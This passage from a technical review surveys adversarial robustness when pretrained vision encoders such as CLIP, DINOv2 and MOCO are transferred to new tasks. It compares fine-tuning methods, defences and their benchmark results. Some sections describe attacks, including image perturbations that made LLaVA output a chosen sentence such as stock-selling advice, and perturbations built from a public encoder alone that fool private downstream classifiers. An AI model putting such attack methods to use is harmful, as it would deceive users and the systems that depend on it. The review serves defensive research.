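Shafahi and colleagues looked for a compromise between freezing the encoder and letting it change freely. They fine-tuned the whole network on clean images but added a penalty whenever its features moved away from those of the original robust encoder:

$$\min_{W,\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(W g_\theta(x),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\|g_\theta(x)-g_0(x)\|_2\Big].$$

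Here $g_\theta$ is the encoder in training, $g_0$ is the original, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the first half of training, they updated only the head. They computed the original features once and stored them, so the method needed neither adversarial examples nor repeated passes through a second network. These are the results of moving a CIFAR-100 encoder to CIFAR-10:

| Penalty strength λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (8/255) |
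|---|---|---|
| Encoder frozen | 72.1% | 17.7% |
| 0.1 | 73.4% | 18.6% |
| 0.01 | 77.7% | 17.6% |
| 0.005 | 79.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.0025 | 81.9% | 15.4% |
| 0.001 | 86.2% | 4.7% |
| 0.0000001 | 89.1% | 0.6% |

With a penalty weight λ of 0.005, the classifier gained 7 points of clean accuracy over the frozen encoder and lost almost no robust accuracy. With a much weaker penalty, it lost nearly all its robustness. The best λ depends on the task. When Shafahi and colleagues transferred an encoder from one half of CIFAR-100's classes to the other, λ = 0.005 cut robust accuracy from 15.86 to 10.52 per cent, while λ = 0.01 kept it at 15.68 per cent and added 5 points of clean accuracy.

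The penalty compares features only on clean images. An encoder could match the original on all of them and still be unstable under small perturbations, so the penalty does not guarantee robustness. It probably works because training starts from the robust weights and little pushes them far from there. The method improves clean accuracy but still leaves the model less robust than adversarial training does on CIFAR-10.

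### Adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network

Making up that shortfall usually requires training on adversarial examples from the new task, and the drift penalty may then hinder that training. In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) added the penalty to adversarial fine-tuning of a robust ImageNet encoder. It improved neither clean nor robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and on Caltech-256 it slightly raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy. They suspect that the penalty kept the encoder too close to its original features.

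Their alternative preserves only the averages and spreads that the network uses to rescale its features. It trains two copies of the network that share all their main weights, but one rescales features with statistics from pretraining and the other with statistics from the new data. Averaged over five datasets, this raised clean accuracy by 2.2 points and robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.2 points compared with plain adversarial fine-tuning.

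Many methods train on clean and adversarial images together, and the two losses often pull the encoder's weights in nearly unrelated directions. To avoid this, *AutoLoRa* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2023) sends the clean images through an added low-rank branch, so only the adversarial loss updates the encoder directly. The branch exists only during training, when its predictions on clean images also serve as targets for the main network. Under AutoAttack, AutoLoRa was more accurate than TWINS on all six datasets tested, but by at most 3 points.

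The choice of encoder can matter much more than these refinements, especially when data is scarce. Xu and colleagues used AutoLoRa to fine-tune two encoders, one adversarially trained at 8/255 and one ordinary. Switching from the adversarially trained encoder to the ordinary one lowered robust accuracy under PGD from 33.3 to 27.2 per cent on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images, and from 27.6 to 9.6 per cent on a texture dataset with 2,760.

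Most published encoders are not robust, so developers often have to start from an ordinary one. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, found that adversarial fine-tuning of ordinary encoders often fails because the network takes too long to begin learning the new task. With an ordinary Swin encoder and a radius of 4/255, accuracy began to rise around round 10 of 50 on Caltech-256, but only after round 30 on Aircraft, a set of similar-looking aeroplanes. To fix this, they train on clean images for the first 12 rounds, increase the radius steadily until round 37, and then hold it at its full value. The increase has to be gradual. When they switched Swin straight from clean images to 4/255 at round 12, clean accuracy on a set of car photographs fell to 1.9 per cent.

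The next table shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 4/255, for ConvNeXt, a convolutional image network. The attack was an improved version of PGD.

| New task | Ordinary encoder, fixed radius | Ordinary encoder, rising radius | Robust encoder, fixed radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.6% / 4.5% | 78.4% / 38.0% | 78.3% / 62.0% |
| Cars | 69.6% / 43.2% | 88.9% / 57.7% | 86.1% / 68.4% |
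| Caltech-256 | 83.3% / 61.5% | 89.4% / 61.5% | 85.2% / 67.1% |

Gradually increasing the radius prevented training from failing on the hardest task, but the robust encoder's robust accuracy was still 6 to 24 points higher. For robust encoders, this schedule is usually a poor choice if robustness is the priority. On Aircraft, it lowered the robust ConvNeXt's robust accuracy from 62.0 to 49.7 per cent, perhaps because early training on clean images removed some of the robustness the encoder started with.

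Liu and colleagues called robust pretraining indispensable, and Hua and colleagues argued much the same. But in one of Ngnawé's results, an ordinary CLIP ConvNeXt fine-tuned with the rising radius reached 74.1 per cent robust accuracy on Cars, compared with 68.4 per cent for the robust ImageNet encoder. A robust encoder therefore isn't always the best available starting point if the developer can fine-tune the whole model adversarially. CLIP had seen far more images, however, so the result doesn't show that ordinary pretraining is better on equal data.

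Developers may also be able to add robustness without changing the encoder. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) proposes training a separate robust auto-encoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, and passing every image through it first. Training the auto-encoder requires no access to the main model, which would suit developers who cannot change that model's weights.

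### Choosing between them

Comparing linear probing with full fine-tuning on clean images takes little compute and can suggest whether an adversarially trained head will be enough. Hua and colleagues measured the relative difference in accuracy between the two methods on clean images, and the relative difference in robust accuracy after adversarial training. The two differences had a correlation of 0.896. On Caltech-256, the clean probe on Swin was 3 per cent less accurate than the fine-tuned network, and the adversarially trained probe was 11 per cent more robust than the adversarially fine-tuned network. On CIFAR-10, the clean probe was 8 per cent less accurate and the adversarially trained probe was 37 per cent less robust.

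A developer could therefore train two classifiers on clean images and use the gap between them to decide whether to unfreeze the encoder for adversarial training. The correlation is less certain than it looks because it comes from 51 models and only five datasets. Hua and colleagues paired every probing run with every fine-tuning run on the same dataset, so many of the points share a model.

If the probe nearly matches the fine-tuned network and the expected attacks stay within the encoder's training radius, an adversarially trained head is a good choice. If the probe is clearly worse and there is plenty of labelled data, adversarially fine-tuning the whole network, starting from an adversarially trained head, should give more robustness. With only a few images per class, Shafahi's results support leaving the encoder frozen and training the head on clean images.

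A developer who cannot do any adversarial training should normally leave the encoder frozen, or fine-tune it with a drift penalty if clean accuracy is too low. Fine-tuning on clean data without the penalty makes sense mainly when the frozen classifier has already lost its robustness, as on Fashion-MNIST with the ImageNet encoder, and the evidence for it covers only very small perturbations.

The choice also depends on the number of tasks, because full fine-tuning produces a separate encoder for each one, whereas a frozen encoder can serve them all with a small head per task. Adapters, LoRA and bias tuning fall in between, adding a small set of extra weights per task. On CIFAR-10, all three came within about 4 points of full adversarial fine-tuning in accuracy under AutoAttack, while an adversarially trained head alone was 28 points behind.

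## Do self-supervised and image-text encoders pass on their robustness?

Most of the robust encoders described so far came from classifiers adversarially trained on labelled photographs. The margin argument also applies to encoders trained without labels, as long as their features move little. Many of the encoders that developers reuse, such as DINOv2, were trained without class labels through self-supervised learning, in which the training targets come from the data itself.

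Self-supervision does not make an encoder robust. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* trained linear heads on the Aircraft dataset for eight ordinary encoders, seven of them self-supervised. On average, attacks removed between 64 and 73 per cent of each classifier's accuracy. To be robust, a self-supervised encoder still needs adversarial training, using a loss that doesn't require labels.

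### Adversarial training without labels

Contrastive learning makes two random variants of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. It trains the encoder to give these variants similar features and to give other images different ones. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) added an attacker to this procedure.

A small extra network, the projector, turns the encoder's features into a vector. Let $z$ be the vector for one variant, $z_+$ the vector for the other, and $z_1,\dots,z_m$ the vectors for other images. The loss is

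$$\ell = -\log\frac{e^{s(z,z_+)/\tau}}{e^{s(z,z_+)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^m e^{s(z,z_i)/\tau}},$$

where τ is a constant and $s$ is the cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length 1. The attacker perturbs the first variant to raise this loss, which makes the image harder to tell from the others. Training then lowers the loss, treating the perturbed variant as one more version of the same image.

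The other images in the loss prevent the encoder from achieving stability by discarding all information about its input. A constant encoder would make all the similarities equal, so its loss would be $\log(m+1)$, no better than guessing which vector belongs to the same image.

After training, a linear head replaces the projector. The loss limits how far the projector's output moves, but the features underneath could move further, which leaves a small gap in the argument. In practice, much of the robustness survives. With a head trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, Kim and colleagues' encoder had 83.7 per cent clean accuracy and 40.3 per cent robust accuracy against PGD at 8/255. An ordinary contrastive encoder had 91.3 per cent clean and 0.6 per cent robust accuracy, and a network adversarially trained with labels had 81.6 and 44.5 per cent.

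### Three tests of a label-free encoder

Researchers usually test these encoders with a linear head trained on clean images, a linear head trained adversarially, or adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports all three for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It compares pretraining with labels to three contrastive methods: one by Kim and colleagues, one by Jiang and colleagues (2020), and its own, AdvCL. All figures are robust accuracies at 8/255.

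| Adversarial pretraining | Clean head, PGD | Adversarial head, PGD | Full fine-tuning, PGD | Clean head, AutoAttack | Full fine-tuning, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 44.4% | 46.8% | 49.9% | 42.2% | 46.2% |
| Kim and colleagues | 39.5% | 43.1% | 51.4% | 28.4% | 47.9% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 42.9% | 45.4% | 52.8% | 39.1% | 49.3% |
| AdvCL | 50.5% | 52.0% | 52.8% | 42.6% | 49.8% |

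AdvCL with a clean head is about 2 points below full adversarial fine-tuning under PGD but 7 points below it under AutoAttack, so freezing the encoder loses more robustness than the PGD result suggests. AdvCL's lead over pretraining with labels also shrinks under AutoAttack, from 6 points to less than half a point. With a clean head, accuracy under AutoAttack is 8 points lower than under PGD for AdvCL and 11 points lower for Kim's method, but only 2 points lower for the encoder pretrained with labels. PGD therefore probably misses many perturbations that harm the contrastive encoders. Label-free pretraining can match pretraining with labels when the encoder stays frozen, but these results don't show a clear advantage. With full fine-tuning, label-free pretraining was 2 to 4 points better.

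AdvCL differs from earlier methods mainly by perturbing whole images, as a real attacker would, rather than random crops. In a separate comparison, switching to whole images raised accuracy under PGD attack from 43.5 to 50.2 per cent. AdvCL also clusters the images and uses the cluster numbers as substitute labels. The clusters came from the features of a different encoder, pretrained on ImageNet, so AdvCL benefited indirectly from many more images than CIFAR-10 contains.

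The results in the table favour every method, because the encoders were pretrained on the CIFAR-10 training images. Fan and colleagues also transferred the CIFAR-10 encoders to STL-10, a photograph dataset with nearly the same ten classes. Under AutoAttack, AdvCL with a clean head reached 25.7 per cent, compared with 22.3 per cent for the encoder pretrained with labels and 34.7 per cent for AdvCL after full adversarial fine-tuning. The frozen AdvCL encoder thus kept 74 per cent of the fully fine-tuned network's robust accuracy, down from 86 per cent on CIFAR-10.

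Kim and colleagues repeated Shafahi's transfers between the CIFAR datasets with a smaller network. Their robust accuracy was 18.6 per cent from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and 15.3 per cent in the other direction, against Shafahi's 17.7 and 11.6. They did not test these transfers with AutoAttack, and the large drop shown for their encoder in the table makes such small leads doubtful.

*Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (2022) splits training into two stages. An encoder first learns good features without adversarial examples, and its outputs then serve as the targets for adversarial training. The same idea suits encoders that have already been trained at great expense, the best known being CLIP.

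### CLIP's classifier is a linear head

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs, using a contrastive loss that brings each image's features close to those of its own text. To classify an image, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a cat", and chooses the class whose text is most similar to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no training images for the task.

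Let $g$ be the image encoder and $u_k$ the text encoder's output for class $k$, scaled to length 1. As Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) write in *Robust CLIP*, the score of class $k$ is the cosine similarity

$$f_k(x)=u_k\cdot\frac{g(x)}{\|g(x)\|_2}.$$

This is a linear head on normalised features, with the text vectors as its weight rows. The margin condition therefore applies to the normalised features. It applies equally to the raw features, because dividing by $\|g(x)\|_2$ scales all of an image's scores by the same factor.

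The margins can be narrow. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.28 with the text for its own class and 0.24 with the text for another class, and the similarity between the two texts is 0.8. The distance between the two weight vectors is then $\sqrt{2-2\times0.8}$, or about 0.63, and the normalised margin is 0.04/0.63, or about 0.06. A shift of about 6 per cent of the feature vector's length, in the right direction, is enough to change the prediction.

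The condition assumes that the weights stay fixed. An attacker who can alter the class texts changes the weights, and a robust image encoder does not prevent this. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained robust text encoders, which address this problem. In their text classification tests, these encoders raised robust accuracy by more than 9.9 points for every model and dataset.

### TeCoA and FARE

Mao and colleagues introduced the first widely used method for making CLIP's image encoder robust, TeCoA, in 2023. It is adversarial training of the zero-shot classifier on ImageNet, with the text encoder frozen:

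$$\min_g\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log\frac{e^{f_y(x+\delta)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x+\delta)}}\Big].$$

The sum runs over ImageNet's thousand classes. Schlarmann and colleagues see two problems with this loss. It depends on the features only through their similarity to the texts for those classes, so training can distort the distinctions that other tasks need. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the feature vector, so training can change the length arbitrarily, which harms any system that uses the raw features.

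Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor texts. It keeps a copy $g_0$ of the original encoder and trains the new one to give perturbed images the features that the original gave the clean ones:

$$\min_g\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|g(x+\delta)-g_0(x)\|_2^2\Big].$$

Unlike Shafahi's drift penalty, this loss limits displacement as well as drift. Let $r$ be the largest distance in the brackets for a given image. The clean features have drifted by at most $r$, since δ = 0 is an allowed perturbation. By the triangle inequality, no attack can then move them by more than $2r$.

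If an existing linear head classified the original features $g_0(x)$ with a normalised margin greater than $r$, it makes the same prediction with the new encoder for every allowed perturbation, without retraining. This holds for any classes, which is why FARE should suit unseen tasks better than TeCoA. But training makes $r$ small only on ImageNet photographs, and it may be much larger on, say, satellite images.

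### Results on thirteen other tasks

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP encoder with each method for two passes over ImageNet, using about 0.2 per cent of the computation of CLIP's original training. They tested zero-shot classification on ImageNet and 13 other datasets, using the first two attacks from AutoAttack. The original CLIP had practically no robust accuracy on any of them, even at 2/255. Averaged over the 13 other datasets, FARE trained at 4/255 lowered clean accuracy from 73.1 to 61.1 per cent. It raised robust accuracy from 0 to 45.9 per cent at 2/255 and to 32.4 per cent at 4/255.

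The average hides large differences between tasks. Both robust encoders in this table were trained at a radius of 4/255, and robust accuracy is measured at the same radius.

| Dataset | Original CLIP, clean | FARE, clean | FARE, robust | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9% | 70.4% | 33.3% | 75.2% | 44.3% |
| Average of the 13 others | 73.1% | 61.1% | 32.4% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
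| STL-10 | 99.3% | 96.0% | 74.4% | 93.4% | 74.3% |
| Pets | 93.2% | 87.1% | 50.7% | 76.1% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 77.7% | 34.6% | 79.6% | 37.1% |
| Cars | 77.9% | 63.8% | 12.7% | 37.9% | 8.4% |
| Aircraft | 31.8% | 22.0% | 2.6% | 11.8% | 2.1% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6% | 18.3% | 11.1% | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| PCAM (tissue samples) | 52.0% | 50.0% | 50.2% | 50.0% | 44.0% |

Of the images that the FARE classifier got right without an attack, it still got more than three quarters right under attack on STL-10, compared with a fifth on Cars. EuroSAT has ten classes, so a robust accuracy of 11.1 per cent is about what guessing would give.

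The PCAM row is misleading. The task has two classes, so a classifier that gave the same answer for every image would score about 50 per cent and be perfectly robust. FARE's figures look like those of such a classifier. Without PCAM, average robust accuracy at 4/255 falls to 31.0 per cent for FARE and 30.9 per cent for TeCoA, which cuts FARE's lead from half a point to 0.1 points.

TeCoA's robust accuracy on ImageNet is 11 points higher than FARE's because TeCoA was trained on ImageNet's labels. On other datasets, FARE's main advantage is clean accuracy, which is 7 points higher on average and 26 points higher on Cars. Its average robust accuracy is also 3.6 points higher under attacks at 2/255. When both methods were trained at 2/255 instead, TeCoA was more robust to attacks at 4/255, with 27.0 per cent accuracy against FARE's 20.5. The theoretical case for FARE is therefore stronger than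 the evidence that it improves robustness on unseen tasks, though it reduces clean accuracy on them much less than TeCoA does.

### Limiting drift more strictly

Several later methods try to reduce the loss of clean accuracy. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, found that clean accuracy under FARE can fall sharply early in training, especially at large radii, and may not recover. They keep FARE's loss but add a limit on how far the clean features may drift from the original ones:

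$$\|g(x)-g_0(x)\|_2^2\ \le\ \rho\,\|g_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

A small network sets the strength of the penalty for each image and raises it where the drift exceeds the limit.

On the same 13 datasets, with a smaller CLIP encoder and a training radius of 4/255, LORE had 50.2 per cent clean accuracy and 22.5 per cent robust accuracy at 4/255. The FARE encoder that Khodabandeh and colleagues trained for comparison had 44.7 and 18.2 per cent. But Schlarmann and colleagues reported 48.6 and 21.9 per cent for their own FARE version of this encoder, which reduces LORE's gains to 1.6 points in clean accuracy and 0.6 points in robust accuracy. This comparison is approximate because the two groups' evaluations may differ slightly.

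FARE and LORE also work for image encoders that have no paired text encoder. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) applies FARE to DINO and DINOv2, and notes that TeCoA cannot be used directly on them because it needs class texts. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) finds DINOv2 extremely vulnerable even to attacks that don't use the downstream task. It proposes defending the model with much less compute, by learning ten extra input tokens from 1,600 images.

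Khodabandeh and colleagues tested DINOv2 with a fixed classification head on ImageNet, which is close to linear probing. With a training radius of 8/255, the larger of their two FARE encoders had 69.4 per cent clean accuracy and 44.1 per cent robust accuracy at 4/255. LORE had 80.5 per cent clean and 48.5 per cent robust accuracy. They used a single attack, and the encoders had been fine-tuned on ImageNet images, so these figures are weak evidence of robustness on a new task.

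### Adversarial training on image-text pairs

Other researchers think the problem is any fine-tuning on ImageNet. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP model adversarially from the start, on about a billion images and captions from the web. During training, an attacker perturbs images so that they match the wrong captions, and the model learns to match them to the right ones. They compared the resulting model, ΔCLIP, with FARE and TeCoA on 1,000 random images from each dataset.

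| Robust accuracy at 4/255 | FARE | TeCoA | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 35.4% | 42.5% | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.2% | 29.7% | 68.0% |
| Cars | 12.7% | 8.5% | 88.0% |
| Aircraft | 2.4% | 2.0% | 30.4% |
| EuroSAT | 11.1% | 6.5% | 5.0% |

ΔCLIP's clean accuracy on Cars was 91.7 per cent, and attacks barely lowered it, so a model can evidently learn to tell similar cars apart robustly. Wang and colleagues suspect that FARE and TeCoA overfit to ImageNet, whose classes do not separate most car models, while web captions often name them. ΔCLIP still failed on satellite images.

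The table does not isolate the effect of the data, because ΔCLIP is also a larger network that takes larger images and was trained for about a week on a large cluster of specialised chips. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) gives some evidence that the data matters even on a small scale. It finds that adversarially fine-tuning an existing CLIP on web images and their texts makes it considerably more robust than earlier fine-tuning methods do. The same kind of contrastive loss on ImageNet brought no such improvement. With 100,000 image-text pairs, a medium-sized CLIP encoder averaged 56.1 per cent clean accuracy over 14 datasets and 33.6 per cent under AutoAttack with a small perturbation budget of 1/255.

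### Inside vision-language models

Many vision-language models feed features from a frozen CLIP encoder into a language model. The margin condition does not apply here because a language model is not a linear head, but stable features should still help. Schlarmann and colleagues tested this by replacing the encoder in LLaVA, an open model of this type, without retraining anything.

The original LLaVA answered 74.5 per cent of a set of general questions about photographs correctly, and none under attack at 4/255. With the FARE encoder, it answered 68.3 per cent correctly, and 30.5 per cent under attack. A second kind of attack was meant to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. At 4/255, this worked in all 150 attempts with the original encoder and in none with FARE.

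FARE's loss covers only a single summary vector from the encoder's output, while LLaVA reads the features of every image patch from the layer before last. Surprisingly, those features also became more stable. In Mousavi's speech encoder, by contrast, stabilising only the last layer left the others vulnerable.

Stronger attacks reduce the benefit. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, trained LLaVA in the usual way with several robust encoders and attacked the resulting models at 8/255, twice FARE's training radius. Averaged over four sets of questions, accuracy with FARE was 25.9 per cent under a single attack, but 14.2 per cent under a sequence of attacks that continued on the images that had resisted. An encoder of the same size, adversarially pretrained on web images and texts, had 25.9 per cent accuracy under the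 harder test, so size cannot explain its advantage over FARE.

Malik and colleagues blame FARE's requirement that the new features stay close to the original ones, which makes the encoder easy to swap in but limits how robust it can become. That is plausible, but the web-trained encoder also had far more varied training data, and their other results fit this explanation at least as well. Two larger encoders with the same kind of web pretraining, then adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet, did worse than the smaller encoder, which was not fine-tuned on ImageNet.

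They also devised a test that amounts to fitting a linear head without labels. They learned a matrix that maps a frozen robust encoder's features onto CLIP's, then classified images with CLIP's text vectors. The matrix and text vectors combine into one set of weights, so the whole classifier is linear in the robust features. At a perturbation size of 1/255, encoders with adversarial image-text pretraining stayed robust on a range of datasets, while those adversarially trained only on ImageNet did noticeably worse.

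Adversarial training of LLaVA itself helped only when the encoder was already robust. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, it lowered clean accuracy on the questions from 54.5 to 36.5 per cent and left accuracy at zero under the harder attack. With the web-trained robust encoder frozen, it raised accuracy under that attack from 25.9 to 30.2 per cent. When Malik and colleagues let this training update the encoder as well, the quality score of the model's captions under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1.

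## Can an attacker succeed with access to the encoder alone?

Most of the robust accuracies so far were measured against attackers who know the whole classifier. In practice, the encoder is often public while the head is private. An attacker can then download the encoder and compute how changing an image changes its features, without knowing the head's weights or the classes it distinguishes. This attacker cannot target a decision boundary and has to target the features instead.

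An attacker can try to push an image's features as far as possible from their clean position, hoping that they cross a decision boundary. Nern and colleagues' sensitivity score measures how far the features can move. But Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* that the features may move without leaving the region of their own class.

The other aim is to move an image's features towards those of a chosen image, for example to get a cat classified as a dog. Suppose the private head correctly classifies a photograph of a dog with a normalised margin of 1. If the altered cat image's features are less than 1 away from the dog's, the margin condition guarantees that the head will classify the cat as a dog too. The attacker doesn't need the head's weights to do this, but without them they can't tell how close the features have to be.

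### Two risks that need no labels

*Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (Petrov and Kwiatkowska, 2022) proposes a measure for each aim. Both compare distances within the same feature space, so rescaling all the features doesn't change either measure, an advantage over the sensitivity score.

Breakaway risk concerns pushing. Take two random images $x$ and $x'$, and let $\hat{x}$ be the perturbed version of $x$ whose features move furthest. The risk is the probability that these features end up closer to the other image's than to their own starting point:

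$$\Pr\big[\,\|g(\hat{x})-g(x')\| < \|g(\hat{x})-g(x)\|\,\big].$$

Overlap risk concerns pulling. Let $x_{\to x'}$ be the perturbed version of $x$ whose features come closest to those of $x'$, and $x'_{\to x}$ the reverse. The risk is

$$\Pr\big[\,\|g(x)-g(x'_{\to x})\| < \|g(x)-g(x_{\to x'})\|\,\big],$$

the probability that $x$ lies closer to a disguised version of the other image than to a disguised version of itself.

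For MOCOv2, an ordinary contrastive encoder, the estimated overlap risk was 91.8 per cent and the breakaway risk only 0.25 per cent. The low breakaway risk gives limited reassurance because it compares each attacked image with one random image at a time. When Petrov and Kwiatkowska searched their whole collection, they found that every one of the 1,000 attacked images was closer to some other clean image than to its original.

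They then trained MOCOv2 for ten more rounds on adversarial examples made without labels. The attack pulled features towards another image in the first version, pushed them away in the second, and raised the contrastive loss in the third. Overlap risk fell to zero in all three, and the share of attacked images that stayed closest to their own original rose to 17, 36 and 64 per cent respectively. A linear head's accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell from 67 per cent to between 57 and 60 per cent.

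The zero is partly due to the weakness of the attack used for the overlap figures. The attack took ten steps of 0.001 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so after its random start it could move each pixel by at most 0.01, a fifth of the radius of 0.05.

### Cats that pass as dogs

Petrov and Kwiatkowska also tested whether pulling one image's features toward another's fools a classifier. They fitted a linear head to each encoder on ImageNet and paired photographs of cats and dogs that the head classified correctly. They then used only the encoder to alter each photograph so that its features resembled its partner's. The table gives the share of these altered photographs that fooled the head.

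| Attack steps | Ordinary MOCOv2 | Trained against pulling | Trained against pushing | Trained on the contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.2% | 18.9% | 15.7% | 15.2% |
| 10 | 62.8% | 60.2% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
| 50 | 76.4% | 76.2% | 71.8% | 71.9% |

Extra steps let the attacker search the same radius more thoroughly. Adversarial training therefore made harmful perturbations slower to find but left most of them in place. Someone with the encoder on their own computer can easily run 50 steps, so the bottom row describes the protection better than the top one.

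The radius may explain why so little protection remained. Petrov and Kwiatkowska used a radius of 0.10, or about 26/255, for their example images. If they also measured the success rates at that radius, the test was far harsher than one at the usual 8/255. Nern's CIFAR-100 encoder also had little robustness left near 0.10. The results therefore don't rule out much better protection at smaller radii.

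Petrov and Kwiatkowska reply that the successful perturbations become easier to see. Against ordinary encoders they look like noise, but against the adversarially trained MOCOv2 they distort the picture in meaningful ways and sometimes resemble parts of the other animal. They argue that a human auditor could notice this. That is plausible at such a large radius, but they offer only examples and did not test whether people notice. Auditing also helps only if somebody looks at the images before the system acts on them.

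The same training made MOCOv3, a related encoder with a transformer architecture, more vulnerable to impersonation. The impersonation rate rose from 21.0 per cent to between 22.7 and 38.3 per cent at 3 steps, and from 90.2 to about 95 per cent at 50 steps. The more meaningful distortions did not appear. Petrov and Kwiatkowska suspect that their learning rate was too low for this encoder.

Overlap risk did not predict this, since it fell from 62.8 per cent to below 10 per cent in all three versions of MOCOv3. It also poorly predicts differences between ordinary encoders. PixPro and SimSiam had nearly the same overlap risk, about 40 per cent, but impersonation at 3 steps succeeded 43 per cent of the time against PixPro and 21 per cent against SimSiam. A classifier therefore still needs to be tested even when its encoder has a low overlap risk.

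### One attack on many systems

An attacker who doesn't know the task can still prepare a perturbation in advance and use it against every system built on the encoder. Ban and Dong proposed such an attack in 2022. Zhou and colleagues went further in 2023 with AdvEncoder, which produces a single perturbation for all images without using the training data of either the encoder or the downstream task. Across fourteen kinds of self-supervised encoder, it succeeded on 57 to 94 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and 30 to 72 per cent of STL-10 images.

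An attacker with access to the encoder alone can succeed because systems that share a frozen encoder compute identical features from the same altered image. The attacker therefore needs to find a damaging feature displacement only once. Success still depends on each system's head, because a displacement that crosses one head's decision boundary may not cross another's.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, try the harder task of making the classifier predict a particular class. Their method computes a separate perturbation for each image, which pulls its features towards those of one chosen image. In tests on ten kinds of encoder trained on CIFAR-10, the downstream classifier predicted the chosen image's class in 61 to 100 per cent of cases on average, depending on the datasets. A single perturbation shared by all images did far worse, averaging 9 per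 cent on a set of animal photographs where separate perturbations reached almost 100 per cent.

They do not state the radius, so these rates are hard to compare with others. The radius may have been large, since the altered images were visibly different without a separate penalty on visible change.

Keeping the choice of encoder secret would offer only limited protection. Lei and colleagues prepared perturbations against one encoder and used them on eight others. On average, the attacks succeeded 56 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the source encoder, though all the encoders shared an architecture and a training set. Fine-tuning didn't help much either. After the downstream user fine-tuned the encoder on STL-10, the attack still succeeded 84 to 100 per cent of the time. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) likewise found that perturbations that distort a vision transformer's features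 also disrupt models fine-tuned from it.

These success rates come from encoders without adversarial training, so they show how bad a shared weakness can be but don't measure how a robust encoder would perform. Sharing a robust encoder could be an advantage, because fixing the encoder once would protect every system that uses it.

### Defences against encoder-only attacks

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* presents a defence of this kind, ZePAD. It combines three encoders, each with its own small three-layer head. The defender tunes two public encoders on adversarial images and privately trains the third on clean images. The system averages the three predictions, giving more weight to the more confident ones.

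The main test used AdvEncoder at a radius of 10/255, on encoders originally trained on CIFAR-10. These are robust accuracies, averaged over eleven kinds of encoder:

| Downstream task | No defence | ZePAD, tuned on the same task | ZePAD, tuned on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 52.0% | 73.1% | 73.2% |
| Animal photographs | 54.2% | 88.5% | 73.9% |
| Traffic signs | 17.2% | 74.9% | 55.0% |
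| House numbers | 13.1% | 87.0% | 59.5% |

The setting in the last column is the closest to reusing a robust encoder on a new task. Much of the protection carried over, but it was 20 to 28 points weaker on traffic signs and house numbers than after tuning on the task itself. In each of the four transfers, average clean accuracy was higher with the defence than without it.

An earlier defence, Gen-AF (2024), adversarially fine-tunes the public encoder for each task. According to the ZePAD paper, Gen-AF raised robust accuracy from 35.6 to 62.3 per cent but lowered clean accuracy from 82.0 to 68.7 per cent. The size of that drop is uncertain, because the paper's main tables list the same undefended encoder at 66.1 per cent clean and 46.2 per cent robust accuracy. By those figures, Gen-AF would not have lowered clean accuracy. In the same comparison, on STL-10, ZePAD reached 82.1 per cent clean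 and 73.3 per cent robust accuracy. Standard adversarial training reached only 22 per cent clean accuracy, which suggests that at least some of the competing methods were poorly configured.

That comparison tested both defences against five attacks, including AdvEncoder and Ban and Dong's attack. The attacker knows one of ZePAD's two public encoders or, in a setting the paper calls "white-box", both. As the paper describes them, neither setting gives the attacker access to the heads or the private encoder. The tests therefore don't cover an attack on the complete system of three encoders and the rule that combines them.

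An attacker who knew the whole system would probably do much better. In one experiment on animal photographs, robust accuracy was 35.5 per cent without a defence and 74.7 per cent with ZePAD. Adding the extra encoders without any adversarial tuning raised it to 59.4 per cent. More than half of the gain therefore came from encoders that the attacker had not targeted, and an attacker who knew about them would target them too.

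The better-informed attacker's results are also suspicious. On four of six tasks, average robust accuracy was higher when the attacker knew both public encoders than when they knew only one. Extra knowledge should help an attacker, so the attack seems to have used it poorly. However, the two tests used different combinations of encoders, so small differences may mean little.

### Dithering the image first

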